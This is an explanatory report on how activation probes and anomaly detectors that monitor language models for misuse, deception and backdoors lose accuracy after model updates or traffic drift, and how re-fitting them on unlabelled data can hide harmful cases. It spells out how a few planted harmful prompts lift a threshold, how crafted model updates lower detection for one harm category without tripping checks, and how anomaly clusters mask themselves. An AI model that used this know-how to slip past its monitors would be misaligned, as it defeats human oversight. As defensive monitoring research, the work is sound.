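# Does adapting a safety detector to new data erase the anomalies it should flag?

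## Why safety detectors need adapting and what can go wrong

Companies that run large language models monitor them with automatic detectors. A detector scores an input, or the model's internal state while it processes that input, and flags the case when the score crosses a threshold. Some detectors look for users who want help with a cyberattack. Others look for deception by the model, or for behaviour that someone planted in it during training. Operators fit a detector to the data they have, but the data change when users bring new languages and topics or the company replaces the model. Detectors then lose accuracy, so operators update them on recent data. Those data are usually unlabelled and may contain the cases the detector is meant to catch.

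Suppose an operator has set a detector to flag 1% of harmless prompts, and the company then launches its assistant in Vietnamese. The share of flagged prompts rises to 6%, and a reviewer who reads a sample of them finds mostly homework questions from students. The operator has no labelled Vietnamese prompts, so it takes the million prompts from last week's traffic, assumes that practically all of them are harmless, and refits the detector until it flags 1% of them. Complaints stop. But suppose 300 of these prompts came from people who had found a wording that gets the model to write working malware. The old detector flagged those prompts, but the refit treated them as harmless, so the new detector may let them through. The operator can't tell from the flag rate whether this has happened, because the refit sets the rate to 1% in either case.

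A new model version causes the same problem because every prompt, old or new, now produces different internal states. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, study a frozen detector, which stays as first fitted while the model under it changes. In their worst case, the share of benign prompts flagged rose from about 1% to about 15%. Models change often. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 is dated 1 September, and its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) followed ten weeks later.

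### From hidden activations to a flag

A language model splits text into tokens, pieces about the size of a short word, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, often several thousand long, for each token. These lists are the model's hidden activations.

A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that takes hidden activations as its input. To train one, an engineer collects prompts with the labels "harmful" and "benign", runs them through the model, saves the activations at one layer, and fits a weight to each entry of the list. In Shire and Kim's version the score of a prompt x is

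s(x) = w · z(x) + b

where w holds the weights, b is a constant, and z(x) is the activation averaged over the prompt's tokens and rescaled, so that each entry has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on the training prompts. The probe flags x if s(x) reaches the threshold T. The model computes its activations anyway, so the only added cost is the probe's own arithmetic. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, built probes that performed about as well as a full language model prompted to do the same screening, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

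Companies now use probes in products because they are inexpensive to run. Findings by Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind informed the misuse probes that now run in public versions of Gemini. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic, describes a two-stage safeguard that begins with a linear probe. In a trial on production traffic, the whole system flagged 0.05% of exchanges, while its predecessor had refused 0.38%. Carlini, Lucas and colleagues announced new probes for cyber misuse with the release of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. By September, a probe screened all traffic to Claude Fable 5.1 for cyber-related content and passed what it flagged to a separate classifier. All of these probes look for misuse by users. Detecting deception by the model is harder, and the evidence on it comes from laboratories.

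To set a threshold T for a target false-positive rate of 1%, Shire and Kim score 1,000 benign prompts and place T near the tenth-highest score. The false-positive rate is the share of benign cases the detector flags, and the true-positive rate is the share of harmful cases it flags. Both depend on T. Researchers often instead report AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which doesn't depend on T. AUROC is the chance that a random harmful case scores above a random benign one. A detector that guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1.0.

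A hypothetical detector flags any prompt that scores 6 or more. It scores five benign and four harmful prompts, and then a model update shifts every score by the same amount, up or down.

| | Benign scores | Harmful scores | False-positive rate | True-positive rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As first fitted | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 | 5, 7, 8, 9 | 20% | 75% | 0.95 |
| Every score up by 2 | 3, 4, 5, 6, 8 | 7, 9, 10, 11 | 40% | 100% | 0.95 |
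| Every score down by 2 | −1, 0, 1, 2, 4 | 3, 5, 6, 7 | 0% | 50% | 0.95 |

There are 20 ways to pair a harmful prompt with a benign one. In the top row, the harmful prompt scores higher in 19 of them, so AUROC is 19/20. The exception is the pair in which the harmful prompt scores 5 and the benign one scores 6. Shifting all the scores by the same amount doesn't change which prompt in a pair scores higher, so AUROC stays the same. But the detector then flags twice as many benign prompts as before, or misses half of the harmful ones.

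A probe of this kind needs labelled harmful examples. Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, object that any such collection goes out of date, because new kinds of harm keep appearing and so do new jailbreaks, prompts that talk a model past its safeguards. The alternative is to describe normal data alone and give each new case an anomaly score, which measures how far it lies from that description. A common choice is the Mahalanobis distance,

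d(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

where μ is the mean of the normal activations and Σ their covariance, a table of how much the entries vary and vary together. The formula counts distance in units of the normal data's own spread. If normal activations range widely along one direction and hardly at all along another, a step along the wide direction adds little to the score and an equally long step along the narrow one adds a lot. Doing without labels has a price where good labels exist: on the open model Llama 3 8B, Chen and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.972 for a linear probe trained with labels and 0.913 for the Mahalanobis distance.

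Other detectors first pass the activation through a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that rewrites it as a sum of a few directions from a learned set, called a dictionary. An encoder turns the activation into a much longer list in which nearly every entry is zero, and a decoder rebuilds the activation by adding up the directions for the nonzero entries. Training penalises the rebuilding error and also the size of the entries, which drives most of them to zero. For some of the models in Chen and colleagues' study, an activation of about 4,096 numbers becomes a list of 16,384, of which about 100 are nonzero on a typical input. A detector can use the rebuilding error as its score, since a dictionary learned from normal data should fit abnormal data badly. It can also count the nonzero entries that were always zero on normal data.

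### What an operator can update, and on what data

Taken apart like this, a detector has up to five components that an operator can change separately:

- The threshold, T. Moving it changes how many cases the detector flags and leaves every score as it was.
- The input scaling, meaning the mean and standard deviation that the detector uses to rescale each entry of an activation before it computes a score.
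- The model of normal: μ and Σ in the Mahalanobis distance, or whatever other description of harmless data the score measures distance from.
- The weights, which are w and b in a linear probe and may number in the millions in a detector that is itself a neural network.
- The dictionary of an SAE, to which an operator can add directions, or which it can retrain entirely.

A new threshold cannot change which of two cases scores higher. Every other update on the list can.

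The new data come from three places. An operator may keep a store of benign prompts, often the ones used to set the original threshold. If someone has checked that they are normal, they can serve as a trusted set, a fixed standard to compare new data with, though they reflect how people used the system when they were collected. Live traffic is current and plentiful, but it has no labels and anyone with an account can add to it. After changing models, the operator can also run its old prompts through the new version and record the new activations. Because the prompts are the same, any difference is due to the model, so this doesn't help with prompts in a new language. Shire and Kim's threat model has an attacker for each source: an insider who can write to the stored prompts, a user who contributes to the traffic, and the party that produces the new model.

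Unsupervised adaptation means updating any of the five components on new data without labels showing which cases are harmful. Researchers call it test-time adaptation when a system updates itself on the inputs it is processing. Operators can also use slower methods in which people decide what counts as harmless. For example, after starting Claude Fable 5 with a very broad biology classifier, Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting the rules for what the classifier should block, specified exceptions for benign uses in detail, and asked outside experts for comments. Unsupervised adaptation instead infers what is harmless from the data, by assuming that recent cases are mostly normal.

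### Two opposite errors

Whether that assumption is safe depends on why the data changed. Benign drift is a change in inputs or activations with a harmless cause, such as a new language, topic or model version. Suspicious drift is a change that includes, or may include, cases the detector should flag. The size of the change is a poor guide to which kind it is. A launch in Vietnamese can be harmless and still shift the average activation a lot, while 300 malware requests in a million prompts barely shift it. Both can happen in the same week, as they did in the opening example.

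A frozen detector may flag harmless new data, as it did with the homework questions, or miss harmful prompts that score below the old threshold under the new model or in the new language. Adapting the detector can fix both errors, but the update may also teach it to treat harmful cases as normal. That risk depends partly on contamination, the share of anomalies in the data that the update treats as normal. In one form of this damage, which statisticians call masking, anomalies in the fitting data shift the detector's estimate of what is normal and so lower their own scores.

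Operators hear about false alarms quickly because users complain. Carlini and colleagues expected that blocking traffic would interfere with legitimate security research, and Kramár and colleagues chose cyber misuse as a test partly because harmful requests there look so much like ordinary defensive work. But someone whose harmful prompt passes unflagged doesn't complain, so user feedback alone will tend to favour updates that reduce flags, including bad updates. Operators can resist this, but they have to defend their safety margin each time the flag rate goes up. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1, for example, describes a deliberately wide margin and accepts that some benign uses will be blocked.

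### Missing labels and planted backdoors

Labels would settle most of this, but operators can't simply collect them. Suppose 100 of a million prompts are harmful, and the detector has a true-positive rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1%. It flags 80 harmful prompts and about 10,000 benign ones, so a reviewer has to read about 126 flagged prompts for each harmful one. The other 20 harmful prompts are among the 990,000 or so unflagged prompts, which nobody reviews. An operator will usually have some known harmful cases and can hold them out as a canary set to re-score after every update, but this set only covers harm that somebody has already recognised.

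Reading more may not help with deception, since the output can look exactly as it should. Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) set out a research programme on this problem in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* in November 2022. (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows.) In his example, cameras watch a diamond in a vault, and a model predicts what they will show. The model may predict a picture of the diamond in its place because the diamond will still be there, or because a thief will have tampered with the cameras. The picture is the same either way. Christiano proposes finding the explanation for the model's predictions in a set of cases where the diamond really did stay put, then checking whether the same explanation holds for each new prediction. If it does not, the case is an anomaly, even though the output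 looks normal.

This is mechanistic anomaly detection, which, unlike a plain outlier test, distinguishes abnormal processing from unusual inputs. A safety detector should flag abnormal processing, which can occur even when the input looks ordinary. A model can also process a very unusual input normally. A Vietnamese homework question, for example, is merely an unusual input to a detector that has only been given English. But most working detectors measure distance between activations, and either an unusual input or abnormal processing can make that distance large.

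To test such detectors, researchers need cases where they know which process produced the output. They can create these cases with backdoors, which are behaviours planted in a model that appear only when the input contains a trigger, such as a code word in the prompt. Because the researchers planted the trigger, they know exactly which inputs contain it. Christiano recommended studying backdoors because they involve two clearly different mechanisms, take little effort to set up even in tiny models, and make it easy to tell whether a method works. The detector sees each input as it arrives and only has to recognise the attack, which he expected to be far easier than inspecting a model in advance for a trigger nobody has seen. He also called the set-up "much more artificial" than the distinctions he ultimately cared about. He thought any good method should pass the test, so failure is informative,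 but success is weaker evidence because real deception may not work like a planted backdoor.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, used character names instead of code words. They trained models to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned a character like "Alice" and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it mentioned one like "Bob". The detectors learned normal behaviour from easy questions with Alice-like names, then had to find the Bob-like cases among hard questions with new names. The test therefore mixes benign drift with anomalies, as real traffic does. An earlier version of the data used a single name for each character, so a detector could score well by detecting the name alone, without tracking how the model reached its answer. Adding more names made the task harder on nearly every dataset. Some detectors separated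 the two modes very well on some tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks.

Even this design leaves out much of what operators worry about. The tasks and triggers are simple, and the misbehaviour comes from a faulty heuristic rather than deliberate deception. Johnston and colleagues also had a trusted set, and anomalies were common in their test data. An operator who refits a detector on last week's traffic may have no trusted set and is looking for a few hundred anomalies in a million cases.

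## Resetting a probe's threshold and input scaling

The threshold and the input scaling are the easiest parts of a detector to update, because an operator can recompute either from a thousand prompts without changing the probe's weights. Shire and Kim measured the effects of these updates after a change of model. Some updates restored the detector's intended performance, some made it flag far more harmless prompts than it should, and some made it miss nearly everything harmful. The outcome depended mostly on which prompts the operator used.

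### What a model update does to a frozen probe

Shire and Kim fitted a probe and a 1% threshold on one version of a model, froze both, and scored the same prompts on the next version. Their main results cover 18 cells, where each cell is one model update tested on one dataset at one layer. The models are open, have up to 9 billion parameters, and come from families such as Llama, Mistral, Qwen and OLMo. The prompts come from Aegis 2.0 and WildGuardMix, two public collections with harmful and benign labels. Nine cells, called "base-model cells" below, start from a base model, which has only learned to continue text. The update usually turns it into a model that follows instructions. Eight of the other nine cells start from models that already follow instructions.

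The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten of the 18 cells, eight of which were base-model cells. It fell by more than half in one cell, and in the other seven it neither doubled nor fell by more than half.

The largest rise in the false-positive rate, from 1.01% to 15.12%, came when the base version of Mistral 7B was replaced with its instruction-following version. The true-positive rate also rose, from 39.6% to 79.1%. Both rates rose because scores went up for harmful and benign prompts alike. The probe was no better at telling the two apart, and its AUROC fell slightly, from 0.917 to 0.911. Shire and Kim also tested 250 safe prompts whose wording sounds dangerous. At a middle layer of this model, the probe flagged 5.3% of them before the change and 48.0% after.

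The next release in the same family had the opposite effect. When version 0.2 of the instruction-following Mistral replaced version 0.1, the false-positive rate dropped to about a twentieth of its old value and detection fell from 0.738 to 0.365. Users would have noticed only fewer false alarms. AUROC again barely moved, from 0.978 to 0.973, and it changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of the 18 cells. An operator who re-tested the probe by AUROC after each release would have seen nothing wrong in either case.

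Most of the change in a probe's false-positive rate after an update comes from changes in the mean and standard deviation of the benign scores. Suppose benign scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so that a threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of them. If an update moves the mean to 0.5, the same threshold flags 3.4%, and if the standard deviation also grows to 1.2, it flags 6.4%. Shire and Kim shifted and stretched the old benign scores to match the new mean and standard deviation, then compared the resulting false-positive rate with the actual one. The two rates agreed within a factor of 1.5 in 90.5% of the 63 cells for which they had registered the prediction in advance. When they shifted the scores without stretching them, the rates agreed that closely in 73% of cells. The full adjustment was less accurate in the cases that matter most, with 77% agreement among the 22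 cells whose false-positive rate had really moved.

The damage also depended on the training data. Shire and Kim fine-tuned one Mistral model on general instructions and, separately, on data meant to make it safer. After 25 training steps, the false-positive rate at the worst layer was 21 times its target with the safety data and 1.6 times with the general data. The safety training seems to have moved benign prompts towards the harmful side of the probe. Longer training did not make the damage worse. Shire and Kim did only one run for each dataset.

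The ten-to-one count is not enough to conclude that updates usually cause over-flagging. In the base-model cells, the instruction-following models received prompts without their usual chat formatting, which may explain part of the rise. Whether false positives rise or fall also depends on which positions in the prompt the probe uses. For the nine other cells, Shire and Kim repeated the test with a probe that used only the last position of the formatted prompt instead of an average over the user's words. No false-positive rate doubled, and three fell by more than half.

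### Re-setting the threshold on stored benign prompts

Shire and Kim tested four repairs that need no new labels. The table shows the false-positive rate after each repair in the nine base-model cells, as a multiple of the 1% target.

| Repair | Data it uses | False-positive rate ÷ target |
|---|---|---|
| Re-set the threshold | 1,000 stored benign prompts | 0.98 to 1.02 |
| Quantile transfer | 1,000 traffic prompts, 1% harmful before and after the update | 0.98 to 1.09 |
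| Restandardisation | The probe's training prompts, half of them harmful | 1.01 to 1.71 |
| Restandardisation | 1,000 traffic prompts, 1% harmful | 4.74 to 24.36 |
| Realignment, ridge map | Stored benign prompts, run through both models | Off by more than a factor of 1.5 in 9 of 9 cells |
| Realignment, Procrustes map | Stored benign prompts, run through both models | Off by more than a factor of 1.5 in 6 of 9 cells |

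The simplest repair, resetting the threshold, worked best. The operator runs the stored benign prompts through the new model, scores them with the old probe, and sets the threshold from these scores in the same way as before. The probe's weights and input scaling stay the same.

Re-setting the threshold restores only the false-positive rate. In the Mistral cell with the largest rise, the frozen detector caught 79.1% of harmful prompts after the update because it was flagging so many prompts of all kinds. Re-setting the threshold reduced detection to 35.1%, slightly below the 39.6% before the update. The detector therefore missed more than half of the harmful prompts it had caught while frozen, even though the reference data contained no harmful prompts. That loss may be acceptable to end a 15% false-alarm rate, but the operator should know about it. In most of the other base-model cells,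 detection after the re-set was close to or above its level before the update.

The repair also works only if the stored prompts resemble current use, so it can correct for a new model but not for a launch in a new language.

### Ten harmful prompts among a thousand

A 1% threshold on 1,000 supposedly benign prompts is the lowest score that at most ten of them reach, so it depends on a handful of the highest scores. If some of these prompts are in fact harmful, a good probe should score them above every benign one.

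| Harmful prompts among the 1,000 | Where the threshold lands | Benign prompts it flags |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The tenth-highest benign score | 10 of 1,000 |
| 5 | The fifth-highest benign score | 5 of 995 |
| 9 | The highest benign score | 1 of 991 |
| 10 | The lowest of the ten harmful scores | 0 of 990 |

Shire and Kim put the harmful prompts that the probe scored highest into the reference set and reset the threshold. When ten of the 1,000 reference prompts are harmful, they account for all ten flags that the 1% target allows. The threshold rises above every benign score, and the detector then flags only prompts that score as high as those ten. In this setting, it flagged between 0.6% and 1.7% of harmful prompts across the nine base-model cells. With five harmful prompts in the reference set, detection had already fallen by at least 10 percentage points in four of the nine cells.

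The same count works for any target. If a reference set holds n benign prompts and the target false-positive rate is α, the number of high-scoring harmful prompts that lifts the threshold above every benign score is about

m = nα / (1 − α)

For n = 1,000 and α = 1% this gives 10.1. For α = 0.1% it gives 1.0, so a single prompt is enough. The effect therefore depends on how the contamination compares with the target rate, and an operator who sets a stricter target to spare its users can tolerate less contamination. In the Vietnamese example that opened the report, 300 harmful prompts were among a million. A 1% target puts 10,000 prompts above the threshold, so the 300 could make up only 3% of them and would hardly move the threshold. If those 300 slip through, it is because lowering the flag rate from 6% to 1% releases every prompt, harmful or not, that scores between the old threshold and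 the new one.

Ten ordinary harmful prompts would also do less damage than the ten highest-scoring ones. After a re-set on clean data, the probes caught between 35% and 72% of harmful prompts, so perhaps four to seven of an average ten would score above the threshold and raise it.

Statisticians have studied the same problem in outlier detection. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, consider a detector that compares each new case with a reference set and computes a p-value,

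p = (1 + the number of reference scores at least as high as the new score) / (1 + n)

where n is now the size of the whole set. The detector flags the case if p is at most α. The authors prove that when outliers in the reference tend to score higher than normal cases, the detector flags fewer normal cases than α allows. For ten top-scoring outliers among 1,000 and a 1% target, their bound on the false-positive rate works out at about 0.1%. This looks like good news to anyone who watches only false alarms, but it comes with a loss of detection, which Bashari and colleagues found could be substantial on real data.

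They also tested two ways to clean the reference. The first is to delete the highest scores without reviewing them. Some of those scores belong to normal cases, so deleting them lowers the threshold too far and pushes false alarms past the target. The better method is to have a person label only the highest-scoring items, for example the top 50, and remove just the outliers. In their experiments this recovered much of the lost detection and kept false alarms under control. For a safety probe, that would mean reading a few dozen prompts before each re-set. The method suits this kind of contamination because a harmful prompt raises the threshold only if it scores near the top, where the reviewer looks.

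### Quantile transfer and a rising share of harm

An operator without a trusted store of benign prompts might use live traffic to reset the threshold. Quantile transfer does this by assuming that the share of traffic reaching the threshold should stay the same when the model changes. The operator scores a sample of traffic under the old model and measures the share that reaches the threshold. The operator then scores a sample under the new model and sets the new threshold so that the same share reaches it. As the table above shows, this works well as long as the harmful share of traffic stays at 1%.

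Suppose that 10 of 1,000 prompts are harmful before the update, and that the old threshold flags 4 of them along with 10 benign prompts. Quantile transfer then sets the new threshold so that it flags the 14 highest-scoring prompts in a second sample of 1,000. If the harmful share has risen to 5% by the time the operator takes that sample, perhaps because a new jailbreak has spread, the sample contains 50 harmful prompts and the detector can catch at most 14 of them, or 28%. If the share has risen to 25%, it can catch at most 14 of 250, or 5.6%.

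Shire and Kim's measured rates are roughly in line with this arithmetic. At a harmful share of 5%, detection was 20.5% to 22.9% in the seven Aegis cells and 31% to 32% in the two WildGuardMix cells, where the probes had caught more to begin with. At 25%, it was 3.7% to 6.6% across all nine cells. Detection fell without any tampering because the method raises the threshold until the extra harmful prompts no longer stand out, as if they were a side effect of the new model.

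The operator would get no warning from its usual figures. The flag rate stays at 1.4% by design. At a harmful share of 5%, the false-positive rate fell to between 12% and 31% of its target, so complaints would fall too. More flags may mean that the probe has drifted or that users are sending more harmful prompts, and the operator would need to know the harmful share to tell which. Resetting the probe on stored benign prompts avoids the problem because the reference doesn't depend on what users send that week.

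### Rescaling the probe's inputs

Restandardisation changes the probe's input scaling but keeps its threshold and weights. The operator runs a set of prompts through the updated model, computes a new mean and standard deviation for each entry of the activation, and uses these in place of the old ones. If the model update only shifted and rescaled each entry, this should undo the effect.

Re-estimating a probe's input scaling on a different mix of prompts can change its false-positive rate, even if the model stays the same. Suppose the probe has a single input, which averages 0 on benign prompts and 1 on harmful ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. The engineer trained the probe on equal numbers of each, so the scaling uses a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1.12. One benign prompt in a hundred reaches a raw value of 2.33, which scales to (2.33 − 0.5) / 1.12 = 1.64,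 and the engineer sets the threshold there. Later the operator re-estimates the scaling on traffic that is almost all benign. The mean is now 0 and the standard deviation 1, so a raw value of 1.64 reaches the threshold, and the probe flags about 5% of benign prompts instead of 1%.

The real probes behaved the same way. When Shire and Kim rescaled on traffic with 1% harmful prompts, the false-positive rate was 5 to 10 times its target in the Aegis cells and 22 and 24 times in the WildGuardMix cells. Rescaling on only benign prompts had the same effect. In eight of the nine cells, both kinds of rescaling were worse than leaving the probe alone. Adaptation can therefore make a probe flag too much, even when the new data contains no harmful prompts. The remedy is to rescale on the same mix of classes as in training. Re-running the original training prompts through the new model does this without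 new labels, since the old ones still apply. This brought the false-positive rate to between 1.01 and 1.71 times its target.

Harmful prompts hidden in the traffic sample do less damage when the sample is used to reset input scaling than when it is used to reset a threshold. When Shire and Kim added high-scoring harmful prompts to the sample, detection did not fall by 10 percentage points until those prompts made up 10% of the sample in the Aegis cells and 25% in the WildGuardMix cells. A few extreme values shift an average over 1,000 prompts less than they shift the tenth-highest score, although outliers can also distort means and covariances enough to escape detection.

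### Mapping new activations back onto old ones

Realignment maps the new model's activations to approximations of the old model's, so that the old probe can be applied to them without changing any of its components. To fit the map, the operator runs the same prompts through both models, which gives a pair of activations for each prompt. A ridge map is a linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients. A Procrustes map centres the activations and then only rotates or reflects them, which preserves the distances between them.

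The strongest evidence for realignment comes from *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026), which tested frozen probes for harmful prompts, high-stakes situations, personal information and likely refusals. It covered 2,520 combinations of two open models, twelve kinds of update, and several layers and training runs. Quantisation, which stores a model's weights at lower precision to save memory, reduced AUROC by 0.05 or more in about 2% of combinations, while fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54%. Probes for personal information degraded most and probes for refusals least.

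The activations usually still contained the information after the update. Probes that Duan retrained with labels on the new activations recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC, so the update had moved the signal away from the direction that the old probe uses. In a smaller test of 216 combinations, 111 probes were stale, and realignment without labels repaired all of them. For personal information, AUROC returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, against 0.855 before the update. Random rotations and maps fitted on mismatched pairs of prompts made the probes worse, so the benefit comes from matching each prompt with itself.

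But in that test a repair counted as successful if it recovered half of the lost AUROC or raised AUROC above 0.70, and AUROC does not depend on a threshold. Shire and Kim measured the false-positive rate at the frozen threshold. Realignment preserved AUROC in all their cells, but the ridge map left the false-positive rate off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in every base-model cell, and the Procrustes map did so in six of nine. Realignment preserves the order of the scores but does not return them to their original level. An operator who realigns a probe therefore still has to measure the false-positive rate and probably reset the threshold.

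The two studies also report different losses for a frozen probe. Duan measured a median AUROC loss of 0.037 after LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that takes relatively little compute, while Shire and Kim measured about 0.009 in their own LoRA runs and could not explain the gap. One possible reason is that Duan tested probes at six fixed layers and read only the last token, while Shire and Kim took their main figures from the layer where the probe worked best and averaged over tokens. At other layers, they measured losses as large as 0.106.

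Realignment held up well against contaminated data. Shire and Kim added high-scoring harmful prompts to the data used to fit the map, up to 1% of the set. They expected the false-positive rate to change at least twofold in most cases, but it did so in only 5 of 162. A likely reason is that the fit doesn't assume the prompts are normal. It maps each prompt's new activation to its old one, which the old probe already scores as harmful if the prompt is harmful. This protection should be weaker if the anomaly is in the new model. If an update plants a backdoor and some of the paired prompts contain its trigger, their old activations predate the backdoor, so the fit would pull the abnormal new activations towards normal ones. Neither study tested that case.

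### Checking the probe after an update

Before repairing anything, an operator needs to know whether the threshold is off. Shire and Kim propose a check that uses only stored benign prompts. It computes the mean and standard deviation of their scores under the old model and under the new one, assumes a bell curve for each, and estimates the share of each curve above the threshold. It raises an alarm if that share has at least doubled or at least halved. It would raise one in the earlier example, where the share went from 1% to 6.4%.

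The check was tested on 156 combinations across many layers of the base-model cells. It caught 91.8% of the cases in which the false-positive rate had doubled or halved, and cleared 89.8% of the rest. A rule based on AUROC caught 1.9%. A general test for any change in the distribution of scores caught 96.6% but cleared only 54.3%, because it also reacts to changes that do not matter at the threshold. Counting how many stored prompts reach the threshold did about as well as the bell-curve check, catching 93.6% and clearing 88.6%.

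All of these checks except the AUROC rule use only benign prompts, so they can miss a loss of detection that affects only one kind of harm. To test this, Shire and Kim produced model updates that lowered the probe's scores for one category of harmful prompt and otherwise stayed close to a clean update. For one of three categories, detection fell by at least 10 percentage points in three of five training runs without triggering either the AUROC rule or the bell-curve check. Resetting the threshold on stored benign prompts did not restore detection, because the benign scores had hardly changed.

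A canary set did reveal the loss. Shire and Kim held back between 47 and 99 labelled harmful prompts for each category and measured how many the probe still caught after the update. The canaries raised an alarm in all eight cases where a category had lost at least 10 points at both the frozen and the re-set threshold. They raised no false alarms in 603 trials with clean updates, but this means little because Shire and Kim had chosen the alarm level to produce none. They also designed the canary check after seeing the attack's results, and nobody has tested it against an attacker who knows about it. The check's estimate of the size of the loss was within a factor of 1.5 in only five of nine cases.

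### When the traffic changes

In these experiments the prompts stayed the same and the model changed. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) studies the reverse case, in which the prompts change and four classifiers that score text for harmfulness stay fixed. Its monitor compares the last 100 or 200 scores with a stored reference and raises an alarm when the two distributions differ too much. In each of 800 simulated streams, 500 harmless prompts were followed by 300 of a new kind, such as paraphrased requests or jailbreaks. The monitor detected the change without a false alarm in 86.8% of streams. With the shorter window, detection took about 40 prompts on average. The new prompts were mostly harmful, so the test did not show whether the monitor can tell a harmless change from a dangerous one.

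Another experiment suggests that it often can't. For one classifier, Leong replaced the uniform benign prompts with a mixture that included code, creative writing and longer conversations. The false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%, and recalibrating the monitor on the mixture brought it down to 2.6%. Adaptation helped here, but Leong had first removed every prompt that the classifier scored above 0.5, including 62% of the creative writing. Real traffic would still contain those prompts, and an operator who wanted to remove them safely would have to read them first.

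The monitor is also not sensitive enough to protect a threshold from contamination. In a simulation by Leong, it caught 80% of streams only when about 20% of the prompts in them were of the new kind. Methods that add up small deviations over time lowered that share to 4%, but needed more than 900 prompts. Ten harmful prompts in 1,000, or 1%, are enough to ruin a threshold with a 1% target.

Leong also tested conformal prediction, which uses stored labelled examples to decide whether "harmless", "harmful", both or neither are plausible labels for a new prompt. The plausible labels were meant to include the true one for 90% of prompts. The method can't guarantee this when new prompts differ from the stored ones, and a standard remedy is to give more weight to the stored examples that most resemble the new traffic. Leong estimated the weights with a small classifier trained to tell old activations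 from new ones. For three of the four safety classifiers, it separated them perfectly, so every stored example was rated equally unlike the new traffic and received the same minimum weight. The reweighting therefore had no effect, and the system gave no warning of this.

Compressing the activations to 32 dimensions before estimating the weights fixed this in the cases Leong tried. On jailbreak prompts from public collections, the plausible labels included the true one in 88.5% of cases, up from 55.5%, for Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, and in 89.5%, up from 69.0%, for Google's ShieldGemma. Those prompts were all harmful and the stored examples all harmless, so the test changed both the wording and the share of harmful prompts. The measure also counts a verdict of "both" as correct, although the system treats it as undecided. Leong did not record how often that happened, so much of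 the gain may come from harmful prompts whose verdict changed from "harmless" to undecided.

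## Refitting the statistical picture of normal

A bad threshold reset leaves a probe's weights unchanged, so the probe still scores most harmful prompts above most benign ones. A detector built without labelled harmful examples relies only on its model of normal. If harmful cases get into the data that define normal, the scores change, and the detector may not flag those cases again even if the threshold is moved afterwards.

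The most common detector of this kind scores an activation by its Mahalanobis distance from normal data, squared here to simplify the arithmetic. Refitting recomputes the mean μ and the covariance Σ from new data, which changes both the point the detector measures distance from and how much it weights each direction.

The score works best if normal activations form a single bell-shaped cloud, called a Gaussian. Some detectors use more than one centre. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a guardrail that fits one centre to safe prompts and another to unsafe ones, and treats a prompt far from both as unfamiliar. Across the five larger models that Chen and colleagues tested, a single Gaussian had a mean AUROC of 0.893 and a mixture of several had 0.903. With a threshold that flagged 5% of safe cases, the single Gaussian caught 41% to 64% of unsafe ones.

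### What a refit can repair

A frozen model of normal does badly on new kinds of harmless data. Chen and colleagues tested one of their detectors, which measures distance to the nearest of several clusters of safe data. The test mixture included two harmless sources missing from the data used to fit the detector. On three of six models, AUROC fell below 0.5, meaning the detector tended to score harmless cases as more anomalous than harmful ones. Correcting the scores within each cluster raised AUROC to at least 0.96 on every model, but this required labels for 1% of the unsafe data and 1% of the new harmless data.

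Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) show in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* that a refit may need little checked data. They trained monitors on a restricted set of conversations and tested them on seven kinds of failure missing from that set, including scheming and lies about tool calls. Adding a Mahalanobis detector and a test for improbable text to a safety classifier raised the share of failures caught from 39% to 45%. But the Mahalanobis detector also flagged 98.4% of harmless conversations machine-translated into Swahili. Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the fitting data cut this to 7.6%, and the detector still caught a similar share of the failures.

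Feng and colleagues suggest that developers add harmless anomalies to the training data in this way. Their 20 conversations were safe to add because they knew the conversations were harmless, but μ and Σ are calculated the same way whether or not the examples are harmless. Adding 20 examples of a new jailbreak could presumably have taught the detector to accept that jailbreak just as fast.

An operator can also keep the model of normal fixed and adjust the new cases. *Anomaly Detection under Distribution Shift* (Cao, Zhu and Pang, 2023) describes a way to do this for images, which moves the features of each test image towards those of a randomly chosen normal image. Combined with changes to training, this improved AUROC on images from shifted distributions by more than 10% over earlier methods. The test images can't contaminate the model of normal because they aren't used to update it, but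 the adjustment may also make an anomaly look more ordinary.

### How a cluster of anomalies hides itself

The calculation below is an illustration and not a published result. It assumes that normal activations are Gaussian and that the sample is large enough to ignore sampling error. Activations are centred and scaled so that the normal data have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in every direction. A share e of the new data is anomalous. The anomalies form a cluster with the same spread as the normal data, centred at distance D from the normal mean.

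The operator refits μ and Σ on all of the new data. The mean moves a distance eD towards the cluster, which leaves the cluster's centre (1 − e)D away. The variance along the line joining the two groups rises from 1 to 1 + e(1 − e)D², because two separated groups vary more than one. The cluster's new squared distance is therefore

d² = (1 − e)²D² / (1 + e(1 − e)D²)

As D grows, this approaches (1 − e)/e but never exceeds it, because anomalies that are further out also stretch the covariance more. This effect is called masking, and the table shows its size for a cluster that starts 10 standard deviations from normal.

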